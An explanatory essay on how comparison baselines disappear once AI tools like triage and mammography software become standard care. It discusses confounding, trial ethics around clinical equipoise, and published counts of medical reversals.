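# Keeping comparison baselines once an AI system is the accepted standard

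## What a comparison baseline is and how it can vanish

A comparison baseline is the practice, group or older system against which people measure the current way of doing things. Doctors judge a new drug against patients who take the old one, and a software company can judge a new tool against teams that work without it. Baselines are plentiful while a practice is new, because most people have not adopted it yet, but they become scarce once it is the accepted one. Medicine has had this problem for decades, and it now arises with artificial intelligence (AI) systems in any field where nearly everybody uses the same kind of tool. Users can still count how often things go wrong, but they have nothing to compare the count with.

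### One hospital, 200 deaths

A hypothetical hospital, whose emergency department treats 10,000 patients a year, adopts an AI tool for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a real tool of this kind. It uses a patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate the risk of outcomes such as intensive care or emergency surgery. It then recommends a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, which the nurse may overrule. In the hypothetical hospital, every patient is assessed with the tool, and 200 of them die in its first full year of use.

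The 200 deaths don't show whether the tool has saved lives on balance. If the nurses had kept using their old scale, perhaps 240 of the same 10,000 people would have died, which would mean the tool saved 40 lives on balance. Or perhaps only 183 would have died, which would mean the tool led to 17 more deaths. The hospital's records fit both possibilities, because they cover only what happened to each patient with the tool. Nobody ever sees the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same patients under the old scale.

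Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He writes $Y_t(u)$ for the outcome of a unit $u$ (here, a patient) under a treatment $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ for the outcome of the same unit under a control $c$. The effect of the treatment on that patient is the difference, $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$, but one of the two outcomes is always unobserved. Because an effect is a comparison between two practices, "the tool saves lives" has no definite meaning unless we specify what the tool is compared with. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* gives the example that smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking, and can prevent it relative to smoking two packs.

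The hospital's doctors could not solve this by reviewing the 200 deaths for the tool's mistakes. They would probably find some, but they would not see the cases where the tool had helped. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, separate "counterfactual misses", bad decisions that the clinician would have got right without the AI, from "counterfactual hits", good decisions that the clinician would have got wrong alone. In their illustrative figures for cancer detection, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. Using the AI leads the clinician to find 25 cancers they would otherwise have missed and to miss 10 they would otherwise have found, a net gain of 15. But a missed cancer tends to set off a review and a correct diagnosis does not, so Lehner and Yeo assume that 80% of those misses come to light and only 1% of those finds. The clinic would then know of eight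 patients whom the AI had harmed and, most likely, of none whom it had helped. In triage, the harm could be what goes unseen. If a patient waits too long and dies, the death may look like the ordinary course of the disease, and reviewers would then clear the tool.

### Control arms and randomisation

Holland describes two ways around this problem. One is to assume that things would have stayed as they were. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That is reasonable in a house with sound wiring, but such an assumption is seldom reasonable with patients. The other is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect in a single case. This average is $E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$, the mean outcome if everybody had the treatment minus the mean outcome if everybody had the control. Different patients can supply the data for each mean.

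The hospital could run a trial that uses the tool for 5,000 patients and the nurses' old scale for the other 5,000. The second group is the control arm, the group that does not receive the practice under test. A control arm usually receives the standard of care, which is the practice that the profession expects its competent members to follow, and at this stage that is still the old scale.

If the hospital let nurses choose which patients to use the tool for, they might keep it for the puzzling cases, and the two groups would differ before treatment began. Randomisation assigns each patient by chance, as a coin toss would, so people who are frail, old or have risks nobody recorded end up in both groups in roughly equal shares.

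Suppose that 100 patients die in the group with the tool and 120 in the control group. That suggests a benefit, but only weakly, because a gap of 20 or more would occur about one time in six even if the tool made no difference. The result is also only an average, so it would look the same whether the tool saved 20 people and harmed nobody or saved 50 and killed 30.

### Why last year is a poor substitute

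Many hospitals would instead compare the year with the tool to the year before it, which is cheaper. Say that 240 patients died in the last year of the old triage and 200 died in the year with the tool. If a specialist centre opened across town in the meantime and ambulances began taking some of the most serious cases there, deaths could have fallen even without the tool.

| | Last year, old triage | This year, AI tool | This year, had the old triage stayed |
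|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients | 2,000 (200 deaths) | 1,400 (154 deaths) | 1,400 (140 deaths) |
| Other patients | 8,000 (40 deaths) | 8,600 (46 deaths) | 8,600 (43 deaths) |
| All deaths | 240 | 200 | 183 |

In this invented case, the tool did slightly worse with both kinds of patient, but the total still fell by 40 because fewer severely ill people arrived. The hospital's records would contain only the first two columns. Statisticians call this problem confounding, which occurs when the compared groups differ in something other than the practice itself that affects the outcome. Here, that difference is the share of severely ill patients.

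If the hospital had measured severity the same way in both years, its analysts could have compared patients of similar severity. A triage tool makes even that difficult because it helps determine the recorded urgency level. In the emergency departments that Levin and colleagues studied, the share of visits in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4% after the tool was introduced, so patients rated level 4 after the change are not the same sort of patients as those rated level 4 before it.

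A trend that was already under way can mislead in the same way. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, recommend that before-and-after comparisons of an AI system at least extend the earlier trend forward and measure against that. If the hospital had 320, 280 and 240 deaths in the three years before the tool, extending that line gives 200 for the next year, even without the tool. This method, called interrupted time series, is better than comparing two averages, but it still depends on a guess that the line would have stayed straight.

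Without a control group, a well-known programme in Camden, New Jersey, would have looked very successful. It sent nurses, social workers and health workers to visit people who were constantly in and out of hospital. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care. Patients in the programme were 38 percentage points less likely to be admitted to hospital in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but admissions in the control group fell by a similar amount. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme's patients were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of the control group.

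The explanation is regression to the mean. The programme enrolled people at a bad moment in their lives, and such moments tend to pass even without the programme. When Finkelstein and colleagues instead used the period 12 to 18 months before the programme as the baseline, the probability of admission had *risen* by 29 points. The same programme can therefore look like a large success or a large failure for the same patients, depending on which months the analyst picks. The comparison with the control arm could not rule out a small benefit, but it excluded a fall in readmissions of more than about 6 points, which is far smaller than 38.

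Evaluations of AI tools often have no such check. Levin, who works for the company Danaher Diagnostics, and colleagues compared the 180 days before and the 180 days after the triage tool arrived at three American emergency departments. Visits rose 9.6%, from 81,464 to 89,259. The typical stay became 19 minutes shorter, and an earlier analysis that adjusted for known confounders attributed about 16 of those minutes to the tool. Using one method of counting costs, the team estimated that the hospitals gained $12.6 million. The rollout began in May 2021, so the earliest "before" window probably fell in a pandemic winter, when many Americans were avoiding emergency departments. Some of the extra visits may therefore be patients coming back, though the tool may well have produced much of the change. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that any unmeasured confounding would also bias their financial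 estimates.

### Three baselines that people confuse

"Better than before," "better than without AI" and "better than the last version" are three different claims, though the first two sound alike.

Most people think of a comparison baseline as people working without AI, at the same time and on the same kind of case. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports such a comparison, made over 23 days at a public hospital in Istanbul. Nurses sorted 6,000 patients with an AI system called Infermedica, 6,000 with the Emergency Severity Index and 6,000 with the Manchester Triage System. The last two are long-established scales that need no AI. The hospital ordinarily used a simpler three-colour scale, so the study could not show whether the AI improved on its usual practice. For good safety reasons, the study also left out patients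 who needed immediate life-saving care, for whom triage errors matter most. Boğa acknowledges that the design does not firmly establish cause and effect.

An older AI system is a more convenient baseline, since a developer can often run both versions on the same stored cases. But this comparison measures only whether the new version is better than the old one. Suppose the imagined hospital installs a new version of its tool that would have reduced the year's deaths from 200 to 190. That is a real improvement, but only 183 patients would have died if the nurses had used their old scale.

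Another baseline is how the same people performed before they had AI, which can reveal how the tool has affected them. The best-known examples come from colonoscopy, the inspection of the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study in which doctors' detection of adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI had become routine. The drop looks like lost skill, but in a before-and-after comparison, other changes over the same period may also affect the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so doctors' fatigue could be part of the explanation (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

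*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that was planned in advance. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the first and last phases did not differ significantly. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed at any stage. These results give only limited reassurance about lost skill, because three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and beginners improve with practice anyway, which could hide a loss.

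The distinction matters because a nurse who works without AI today, after years of working with it, may be less skilled than five years ago. In the hospital example, the nurses would once have lost 183 patients a year with the old scale, but suppose they are now out of practice and would lose 215. A new, properly randomised trial would correctly show that the tool, with its 200 deaths, saves 15 lives a year. The hospital would still be doing worse than before it bought the tool.

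### How a baseline disappears

In the tool's first year, a control arm requires nothing unusual of anybody because the old scale is still the standard of care. A few years later, the tool is the standard of care, and the hospital would have to withhold it from patients to create the same control arm. The more firmly a profession believes in a practice, the harder that practice becomes to test. Yet such beliefs have been wrong often enough that medicine has a term, medical reversal, for the finding that an established practice is no better than what it replaced or than doing less.

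Wilder and Zhou mention partner organisations that may see randomisation as inappropriate or undesirable even when an AI system is only just being introduced. Later, ethics committees may reject a trial because clinical equipoise (honest disagreement or uncertainty among experts about which practice is better) no longer exists. Patients and staff may refuse to go without the tool, or staff may no longer have the skill to manage without it. A regulation may require the tool, or doctors may fear a lawsuit if they don't use it. If the baseline was an older system, its maker may have retired it, so nobody can run it again.

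## When is it ethical to randomise against the preferred practice?

Suppose the imagined hospital, five years on, wants to know whether its triage tool still does better than the nurses' old scale. It asks its ethics committee for permission to triage 5,000 randomly chosen patients without the tool. Most of its doctors think the tool is better, so many of these patients would receive care that their own doctors would not choose. Ethicists have argued about such cases since the 1970s, mostly in terms of equipoise, which means uncertainty about which of two treatments is better.

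### From one doctor's doubt to a divided profession

The legal scholar Charles Fried brought the idea of equipoise into research ethics in 1974. A doctor owes each patient the best treatment available, while a researcher owes the public reliable knowledge, and these duties seem to conflict in a randomised trial. As London (2017) explains in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, Fried's solution was that doctors who are uncertain which treatment is better do not knowingly disadvantage anyone by assigning treatments at random. On this view, the individual doctor must be uncertain.

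Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that this requirement makes trials nearly impossible to conduct. People who design a trial of a new treatment have usually collected reasons to think it will work, so they already prefer it before the first patient enrols. If they don't, the early results will give them a preference, and even a hunch would violate the requirement. Each pair of patients adds as much to the final statistical difference as any other pair, so a doctor who feels unable to continue when the result is almost significant should have felt uneasy after the first pair. Freedman pointed to a breast cancer trial that ended because too few patients enrolled, which its investigators attributed largely to doctors not being in equipoise.

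Some trials show the interim results only to an independent committee, not to the doctors. Freedman did not think this helped, because doctors have a duty to find out whatever bears on a patient's treatment. He compared agreeing not to look to failing to phone the laboratory for a test result.

Freedman's own proposal, clinical equipoise, requires uncertainty only in the profession, not in the individual doctor, so honest disagreement among experts is enough. Investigators may strongly prefer one treatment, and even want it for their own families, as long as they recognise that colleagues they consider competent prefer the other. Freedman's reason was that medicine is a social practice. Doctors earn a licence by showing that they know what the profession has validated, and malpractice cases depend on what other doctors do. A private preference that would not convince colleagues does not have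 the same standing as knowledge the profession has validated.

He considered a trial ethical only if clinical equipoise exists at the start and the trial can end it by convincing the clinicians who disagree. The investigators should stop the trial once they believe no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favour the losing treatment.

British researchers widely adopted a different rule, the uncertainty principle. It leaves the judgement to the treating doctor, who need not think the treatments exactly equal. Doctors who feel sure which treatment is better must give it, even if their reasons are poor, and those who are unsure may offer the trial. The rule is easy to apply, and several large trials used it to decide who could take part. Its weakness is that it provides no way to show that a doctor was wrong to be unsure.

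It had critics in Britain too. In *Ethical issues in the design and conduct of randomised controlled trials*, a review for the National Health Service, Edwards, Lilford and colleagues (1998) judged "uncertainty" an inadequate moral basis for trials because the word obscures how likely each treatment is to work and how much the patient values each outcome. They preferred to ask whether, given both, the trial is an equal bet for the patient. For example, a woman who believes AI finds more cancers but also leads to more needless treatment might reasonably have no preference.

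The rules lead to different conclusions once most of a profession has made up its mind. For example, among 100 emergency doctors, 80 might be sure that the triage tool is better, 12 might be unsure, and 8 might be sure that the old scale is better.

| Rule | Which doctors could enrol patients? |
|---|---|
| Fried's equipoise | Those of the 12 who lean neither way, until early results tip them |
| British uncertainty principle | The 12, for as long as they remain unsure |
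| Freedman's clinical equipoise | All 100, if they still regard the 8 as competent experts |

### How divided must the experts be?

Freedman did not say how many dissenters it takes. Johnson, Lilford and Brazier (1991), in *At what level of collective equipoise does a clinical trial become ethical?*, asked potential trial participants how far expert opinion could lean towards one treatment before they thought it unethical to randomise. Half objected once the split went beyond 70:30, and fewer than 3% thought a trial morally justifiable beyond 80:20. The imagined profession, with 80 doctors on one side and 8 on the other, is well past 80:20.

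*Clinical trials in cancer* reports a survey of doctors and lay people about using experts as stand-ins for patients. The experts would say whether they themselves would consent to a proposed trial. Lay people wanted, on average, 64% of the experts to consent before the trial opened to patients, while almost all the doctors accepted a trial if more than half did. Consent differs from preference, since an expert may prefer the tool and still accept the chance of being assigned to the old scale. The reasons for refusing also matter, because a low rate of consent is good evidence of clinical equipoise if half the refusers insist on one treatment and half on the other.

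These surveys measure what people will tolerate, which may not be what is right. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), including London, argue in *Rejoinder* that equipoise does not require an equal division of anything. They reason that if 40% of experts favour a treatment and may ethically give it to all their patients, it cannot be wrong to give a patient a 50% chance of receiving it. The argument does not depend on the 40% figure. London's own test is whether at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend the treatment for that patient, and support from 8 doctors in 100 might meet it.

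The argument seems sound in principle, but a trial also needs volunteers. The survey by Johnson and colleagues suggests that few people would volunteer for a trial justified only because 8 doctors in 100 disagree with the preferred practice.

Experts may also disagree about some patients and agree about others. In *A statistical framework for quantifying clinical equipoise for individual cases*, Parsons, Kulikov and colleagues (2011) describe a way to measure this, which they developed during a British trial of surgery for broken heels. They showed anonymous scans and notes to a panel of 12 surgeons from nine hospitals. Each surgeon spread 100 percentage points over seven outcomes, from "much worse" to "much better" after an operation. For one patient, one surgeon put 70 points on "significantly better" while another put 59 on "no difference". For another patient, each of the five surgeons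 who voted put at least 95 points on some degree of harm. A trial could ethically include the first patient but not the second.

The hospital could use such a panel to find the patients for whom doctors still disagree about whether to trust the tool, and randomise only those patients. Most ethicists would accept this, but it would miss any error the tool makes in cases where every doctor trusts it.

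### What happens as results come in

Freedman's version of equipoise may be fragile too. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* that critics have long asked how it can last once a trial starts to collect data. One of these critics, the philosopher Fred Gifford, bases his objection on the difference between choosing for one patient and setting a policy for everybody.

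Suppose the hospital's trial is half finished, with 50 deaths among 2,500 patients triaged with the tool and 60 among 2,500 triaged without it. With no other evidence, the odds that the tool is better would be about five to one. A doctor choosing for the next patient would pick the tool, but a gap of ten deaths is too little evidence for rewriting national guidelines. The trial can run somewhat longer if equipoise depends on the whole profession's opinion rather than one doctor's, because sceptical doctors need more evidence to change their minds. But when the last sceptic is just persuaded enough to use the tool on her next patient, she may still be far from sure enough to recommend it for every hospital. Clinical equipoise would then end before the trial had produced enough evidence for that recommendation. It would end soonest if all doctors started with the same beliefs, because the same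 small amount of evidence would persuade them all at once.

London replies that stopping early helps fewer patients than it seems to, because doctors who favour the treatment that is doing worse would keep giving it outside the trial, where nobody would learn from the results. This is a good answer while such doctors are still in practice, but it fails once the whole profession uses the AI system, because everyone in the control arm would go back to the system if the trial stopped.

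London also rejects the picture of a trial as one mind that gradually changes its opinion. He imagines a health system with several camps of well-informed experts, each recommending a different treatment. A patient who falls ill may meet a doctor from any camp, and all of the treatments are acceptable care. If treatments A, B and C are each acceptable with certainty, then so is any lottery among them, with probabilities

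$$p_A + p_B + p_C = 1.$$

A treatment that no camp would recommend may not enter the lottery at all, however small its probability.

This account supports response-adaptive randomisation, in which patients become more likely to be assigned to whichever treatment is doing better. The hospital could start at 50:50 and move to 80:20 in favour of the tool. Critics object that this means knowingly assigning some patients to what looks like the worse treatment. London answers that the probabilities represent the sizes of the camps. As evidence grows, the camp that favours the old scale shrinks, and so does a patient's chance of receiving it. Patients who do receive it still get what some competent doctors would have chosen.

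Patients are not owed the tool merely because the average opinion of all the camps favours it, since no actual doctor holds the average opinion or has to follow it. London adds that simple averaging can produce recommendations that depend on facts every expert considers irrelevant, such as the weather in another city.

London acknowledges an apparent consensus that adaptive randomisation is less efficient than a fixed, equal split when a trial has only two arms. This counts against using it to keep a small baseline for an AI system, since comparing the system with its absence involves only two arms. Adaptive randomisation does better with several treatments, a shared control group and outcomes that arrive quickly.

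Some cancer trials, known as "immortal" trials, have no fixed end. Researchers add new treatments as they appear and drop those that fail. Heynemann and colleagues point out that the standard of care may change while such a trial runs, making its control arm outdated. They suggest that ethics committees ask whether anyone has rechecked equipoise for each new comparison, and how the control arm will be checked to make sure it is still appropriate. It is often unclear who should make these checks, and some committees may treat a new arm as an amendment and review it only briefly.

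A trial of triage tools that ran indefinitely would keep its patients safe by updating the control arm, but it would then lose its original baseline. Once the first successful tool became the standard of care, every later tool would be compared with it, and no new patients in the trial would be triaged on the old scale. Records of the earlier control patients would remain, but statisticians disagree about whether to use them, because death rates can change from one year to the next.

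### Do researchers owe participants the best treatment?

The ethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject the premise that all these positions share. As Heynemann and colleagues summarise their view, investigators do not owe participants the duties that doctors owe patients. On this view, a trial is ethical if it avoids excessive risk for the sake of science and if participants understand that they have volunteered for an experiment. Miller and Annette Rid have since defended the separation of research from treatment against Spencer Hey, London and Charles Weijer.

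On this view, the hospital could test its tool even if every doctor preferred it, as long as the risk was modest and the patients agreed. This position is therefore the most useful one for anybody who wants to keep a baseline. But it depends heavily on consent, and patients in trials often wrongly believe that their treatment was chosen to suit them. A patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain would find it especially hard to weigh up a research proposal. People also disagree about which risks are excessive.

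London objects that Miller and Brody give up on clinical equipoise too early. Even if research must sometimes rely on altruism, researchers shouldn't ask for more of it than they need, and a trial in clinical equipoise requires very little. This argument favours running trials while experts still disagree, but it doesn't cover what a hospital should do once they agree.

### Is a control group without AI still acceptable?

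When medical AI was new, experts had good reasons to disagree about it. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) reviewed claims that software could diagnose as well as specialists. Most of the supporting studies used stored images, withheld information that doctors normally have, and compared the software with only a few clinicians, typically four. One system for childhood cataracts had done well in such a study, but a randomised trial found it less accurate than senior consultants. A claim of "expert-level" performance on stored images should therefore not end equipoise by itself.

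Genin and Grote also describe a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which AI advice helped less experienced doctors a good deal and experienced doctors only a little. Experienced doctors rarely dropped a confident diagnosis to agree with the AI, and when they did, they tended to be wrong. A committee could therefore find that equipoise has ended for junior doctors but not for senior ones.

In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked 14 American experts how the ordinary principles of research ethics apply to AI that works without a specialist's oversight. The panel, which included ophthalmologists, bioethicists and patient advocates, answered two surveys and then met, using a real system that screens children with diabetes for eye disease as the case study. Most panellists thought equipoise was much the same for AI as for other medical interventions.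 Several thought it should concern what happens after the screening, such as whether a child gets follow-up care, while two thought screening alone could be enough.

The panel recommended that trials compare AI tools with existing standards of care. This is sensible for a new tool, but once an AI tool is the standard of care, a trial that followed the recommendation would compare one AI tool with another, without a non-AI baseline.

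AI support is close to becoming the accepted standard in breast screening. In early 2026, the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I.* that it should become standard, after a Swedish randomised trial of more than 105,000 women had favoured it. Further trials of 140,000 women in Norway and 400,000 in the United States were under way. Topol acknowledged that these trials suggest the matter is still open, but wrote that enrolling women in a control group without AI "might even be considered unethical".

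He also gave reasons on the other side. Few American women could get an AI reading, and at the largest provider they had to pay $40 for it, so a woman in the control group would lose little she would otherwise have had. Nobody had shown that the AI improved survival, although Topol thought the existing results made this likely. The Swedish trial had tested only one company's software, which had changed substantially since.

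Freedman's test gives a narrower answer than Topol's title because equipoise concerns particular treatments for a particular group of patients. The Swedish trial compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, whereas American clinics normally use one. Its result is strong evidence for one product in one system, and experts can accept it while disagreeing about another product in an American clinic. The American trial therefore still looked defensible in early 2026, though each favourable result would make it less so.

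### The vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau

A planned study in Guinea-Bissau again raised the argument that control patients lose nothing they would otherwise have had, this time with far more at stake. The Bandim Health Project, a Danish-led research group, planned to give some newborns the hepatitis B vaccine at birth and others their first dose at six weeks. The World Health Organization recommends a dose within 24 hours of birth because it helps prevent mothers from passing on the virus, and most babies infected at birth stay infected for life. But Guinea-Bissau's routine programme still started at six weeks.

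The investigators argued that no child would get less than the country's normal care and that many would get an extra dose. They wanted to measure the vaccine's effects on general health and survival, which would be much harder once every newborn received it. Critics answered that experts already knew the birth dose protected babies, and that researchers who could supply it should not withhold it from half of them. Guinea-Bissau's authorities halted the trial in 2026.

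A principle from Edwards and colleagues seems to support the investigators. They hold that when a new treatment is not generally available, patients do not lose by joining a trial as long as the new treatment promises to be at least as good as the standard one. But London considers it wrong to knowingly give someone a treatment that is credibly believed to be worse than "another available option". The disagreement is largely about what counts as "available". The birth dose was unavailable in the country's routine programme, but the investigators could have made it available to every baby in their study.

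Clinical equipoise supports the critics. The vaccine's wider effects on survival may have been an open question, but few experts doubted that newborns should get the dose, and the trial would have randomised whether they did. The size of the possible harm matters as well. Heynemann and colleagues discuss a proposal by Søren Holm and others to assess separately the "randomisation risk", the risk of landing in an arm that researchers know or suspect to be worse. It must be low enough for people to consent to, and they must know about it. A committee could therefore reject the vaccine trial, because a lifelong infection is a great deal to ask parents to risk, and still allow a triage trial limited to minor injuries, where a patient with a sprained ankle might wait slightly longer.

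The investigators were right that a trial is easiest to justify before a practice becomes universal, and Edwards and colleagues likewise conclude that trials should start early in the life of a new treatment. But this advice doesn't help once the practice is already universal.

### Reopening a settled question

Clinical equipoise depends on the opinion of an expert community, and a successful AI system changes that community. In twenty years, perhaps every radiologist will have trained with AI. They may all prefer it because the evidence is good, or because they have never worked without it and would perform badly if they did. A panel like the one that assessed the heel fractures would record the same agreement in both cases.

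London thinks disagreement among experts is healthy, because a community that converges quickly can settle on a wrong answer after a chance result. He concedes that his account needs a rule for when a minority stops counting as reasonable, and that minorities sometimes turn out to be right. A committee could consult people outside the profession's mainstream, such as statisticians, specialists who investigate the system's errors, or doctors in countries that never adopted it. But Freedman wrote about expert clinicians, and he probably would not have let a statistician's doubts outweigh the agreement of every radiologist.

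Freedman also held that a treatment with no support among experts may not enter a trial. He was thinking of Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy whose supporters were pressing for tests. The same rule would block a trial of the nurses' old triage scale once nobody recommended it, even if it had worked well. The rule applies whether a practice lost its last supporters because it failed or only because something else replaced it.

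According to *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, a committee should ask whether experts would disagree if the evidence were widely known, and need not wait for a public dispute. If an audit found that the triage tool was missing strokes in young patients, the committee could conclude that informed experts would now disagree, and approve a trial for that group. Freedman's definition of equipoise covers imminent controversy as well as present controversy.

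This lets someone reopen a question, but only if they already have evidence of a problem. The most direct evidence would come from patients treated without the system, and the profession no longer has such patients. Other evidence, such as an audit or a sudden change in results, might be enough, but an error that leaves no such evidence would never raise the doubt needed to look for it. Miller and Brody's approach avoids this circularity because it permits a low-risk trial with willing participants even when no expert has any doubts. However, none of these positions obliges anyone to recheck a settled practice.

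A committee might also count medicine's general record as evidence. If accepted practices often fail when tested, experts have some reason to doubt even a practice they all agree on. The strength of that reason depends on how often the tested practices fail, and on whether the practices researchers chose to test resemble the ones they didn't.

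## How often accepted medical practices fail when tested

The physician Vinay Prasad helped produce the two best-known counts of medical reversals. For *A decade of reversal* (2013), he and his colleagues read every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice. Of those, 981 tested something new and 363 tested a practice that doctors already used.

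Of the 363 studies, the team classed 146 (40%) as reversals and 138 (38%) as reaffirmations, in which the established practice did better than a lesser one. The other 79 were inconclusive.

Prasad also worked on a larger count, which included only randomised trials. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) covered *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017. They found 3,017 trials of medical practices and classed 396 as reversals, which they give as 13% of the total. But 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which could not be reversed because they were not yet accepted. The 396 reversals are 24% of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices.

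Part of the gap between 40% and 24% may come from what each team called "established". Prasad's earlier team put 27% of its studies in that category, compared with 54% for Herrera-Perez and colleagues. As a share of all studies, including those of new practices, the failures of established practices are much closer, at 11% and 13%.

Two other counts show how much the rate can vary. Qureshi (2017), in *Evidence Reversal*, recounted the *New England Journal* for 2000 to 2016 and found a reversal rate of 54%. He used only randomised trials and classified each as either a reversal or a reaffirmation. Leaving the inconclusive studies out of the 2013 count raises its rate to 51%, which is fairly close to Qureshi's. But 16% of Qureshi's reversals were practices that worked better than doctors had believed, and few people would call those failures. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional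 analysis* found a rate of only 13% in cancer medicine.

| Count | Journals | Tests of established practice | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 (40%) |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 (24%) |
| Qureshi | One general journal, 2000–2016 | 611 | about 330 (54%) |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | Leading cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 (13%) |

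### What counted as a reversal

The 2019 list includes thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. Researchers then randomly assigned about 2,500 stroke patients to wear the stockings or go without. Clots formed in 10% of patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without. Adverse events were more common with stockings (5% versus 1%).

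Herrera-Perez and colleagues listed a trial only if the practice it tested was established and the result was negative. They considered a practice established if a guideline recommended it or if they could prove that doctors used it outside research. A trial usually counted as negative if the practice missed the trial's main goal or failed to beat the older or lesser alternative on an outcome such as death or quality of life. If a trial compared two established treatments, it counted as negative when the more expensive one showed no benefit.

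This gave 415 candidates. The team then looked for a systematic review, which pools the trials on a question, for each candidate and dropped 19 that a review contradicted. Reviews confirmed 209 of the remaining 396 and were inconclusive for 109. The team found no review for the other 78. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the reversal rate among tests of established practice from 24% to 13%.

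Some of the listed reversals rest on weak evidence. One trial compared a sleeping pill, a talking therapy and a placebo in groups of 16, 18 and 12 people. Another, with about 161,000 women, tested yearly mammograms from about age 40 and found 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer. This was counted as a reversal because the result was not statistically significant, but the data were compatible with anything from 34% fewer deaths to 4% more. A trial can fail to show a benefit that exists. Prasad cautioned that a reversal is not the final word, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers identify 146 contemporary medical practices offering no net benefits* (2013).

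Public bodies, charities and other funders outside industry were the only funders of 64% of the 396 reversal trials, while companies alone funded 9%. By comparison, companies funded between 35% and 49% of the trials registered in the US public database from 2006 to 2014. Herrera-Perez and colleagues take this as a sign of how much independent funding matters. They may well be right, but they did not report who funded the trials that established practices passed. Qureshi compared trials that practices passed with those they failed, and found no clear link between industry ties and the chance of a reversal. One possible explanation for both findings is that companies seldom pay to test practices doctors already use, whatever the result would be.

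The peer reviewers, whose objections the journal *eLife* published with the paper, asked whether the definition of a reversal was too permissive, since some of the practices might never have been in wide use. Herrera-Perez and colleagues called this a fair point. They replied that use of the listed practices might range from "some use to near total use", and that finding out how widely each one was used would mean searching insurance or hospital records.

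The reviewers also asked why the team had left out the *BMJ*, which often publishes such results. The team had agreed on three journals with its funder, and those alone had taken 7,000 hours of work. The reviewers further objected that the team had not graded the quality of the trials. It had relied on systematic reviews to judge quality, and had not formally graded those reviews either.

### Why 40% of tests is not 40% of medicine

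Prasad's first count covers only practices that somebody chose to test and whose results one journal chose to publish, which leaves out most of medicine. When the count appeared, Advisory Board (2013), a health care research company, reported that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective, but the count does not support that claim.

Suppose that researchers have tested 10% of all accepted practices and that 40% of those failed. The failures so far make up 4% of all practices. If $u$ is the unknown share of untested practices that would fail, the share of all practices that fail is

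$$F = 0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times u = 0.04 + 0.90u.$$

$F$ is 4% if every untested practice works ($u = 0$) and 94% if none of them does ($u = 1$). The test results can't narrow this range, because its width always equals the untested share. If half of all practices were tested and the failure rate stayed the same, the range would still be 20% to 70%.

Neither extreme is plausible, but getting a single figure requires an assumption about how often untested practices fail compared with tested ones. If untested practices fail half as often, $F$ is 22%, and it is 40% only if they fail equally often.

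There are good reasons to think that accepted practices in general fail less often than the ones that get tested. Nobody runs a trial to check whether insulin works for type 1 diabetes, because the benefit is obvious. Ethics committees mostly approve trials where experts already disagree (clinical equipoise), which tilts the tested group towards doubtful practices. In the 2013 count, 756 of the 981 studies of new practices (77%) found that the new practice beat the standard of care, compared with 38% for established practices. This gap probably arises because people test a new treatment when they expect it to win and an old one when they suspect it doesn't work, since it would be odd if new practices were really twice as reliable as old ones.

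Other pressures push the 40% figure down. A practice may escape testing because a whole profession believes in it or because it earns a hospital a lot of money. *eLife*'s reviewers thought publication bias keeps some reversals from coming to light, although a leading journal may also prefer a surprising result to a dull confirmation. On balance, 40% is probably too high for medicine as a whole, but nobody can say by how much.

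This figure is easy to confuse with another of about 40%. Harris and Buchbinder, in *How doctors are betraying the Hippocratic oath*, cite estimates that around 30% of medical care is ineffective and another 10% is harmful. Those estimates describe the care patients receive, so a useless operation done a million times weighs far more than one done a hundred times. The counts of reversals count each operation as one practice, however often it is done.

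### The drugs that stopped extra heartbeats

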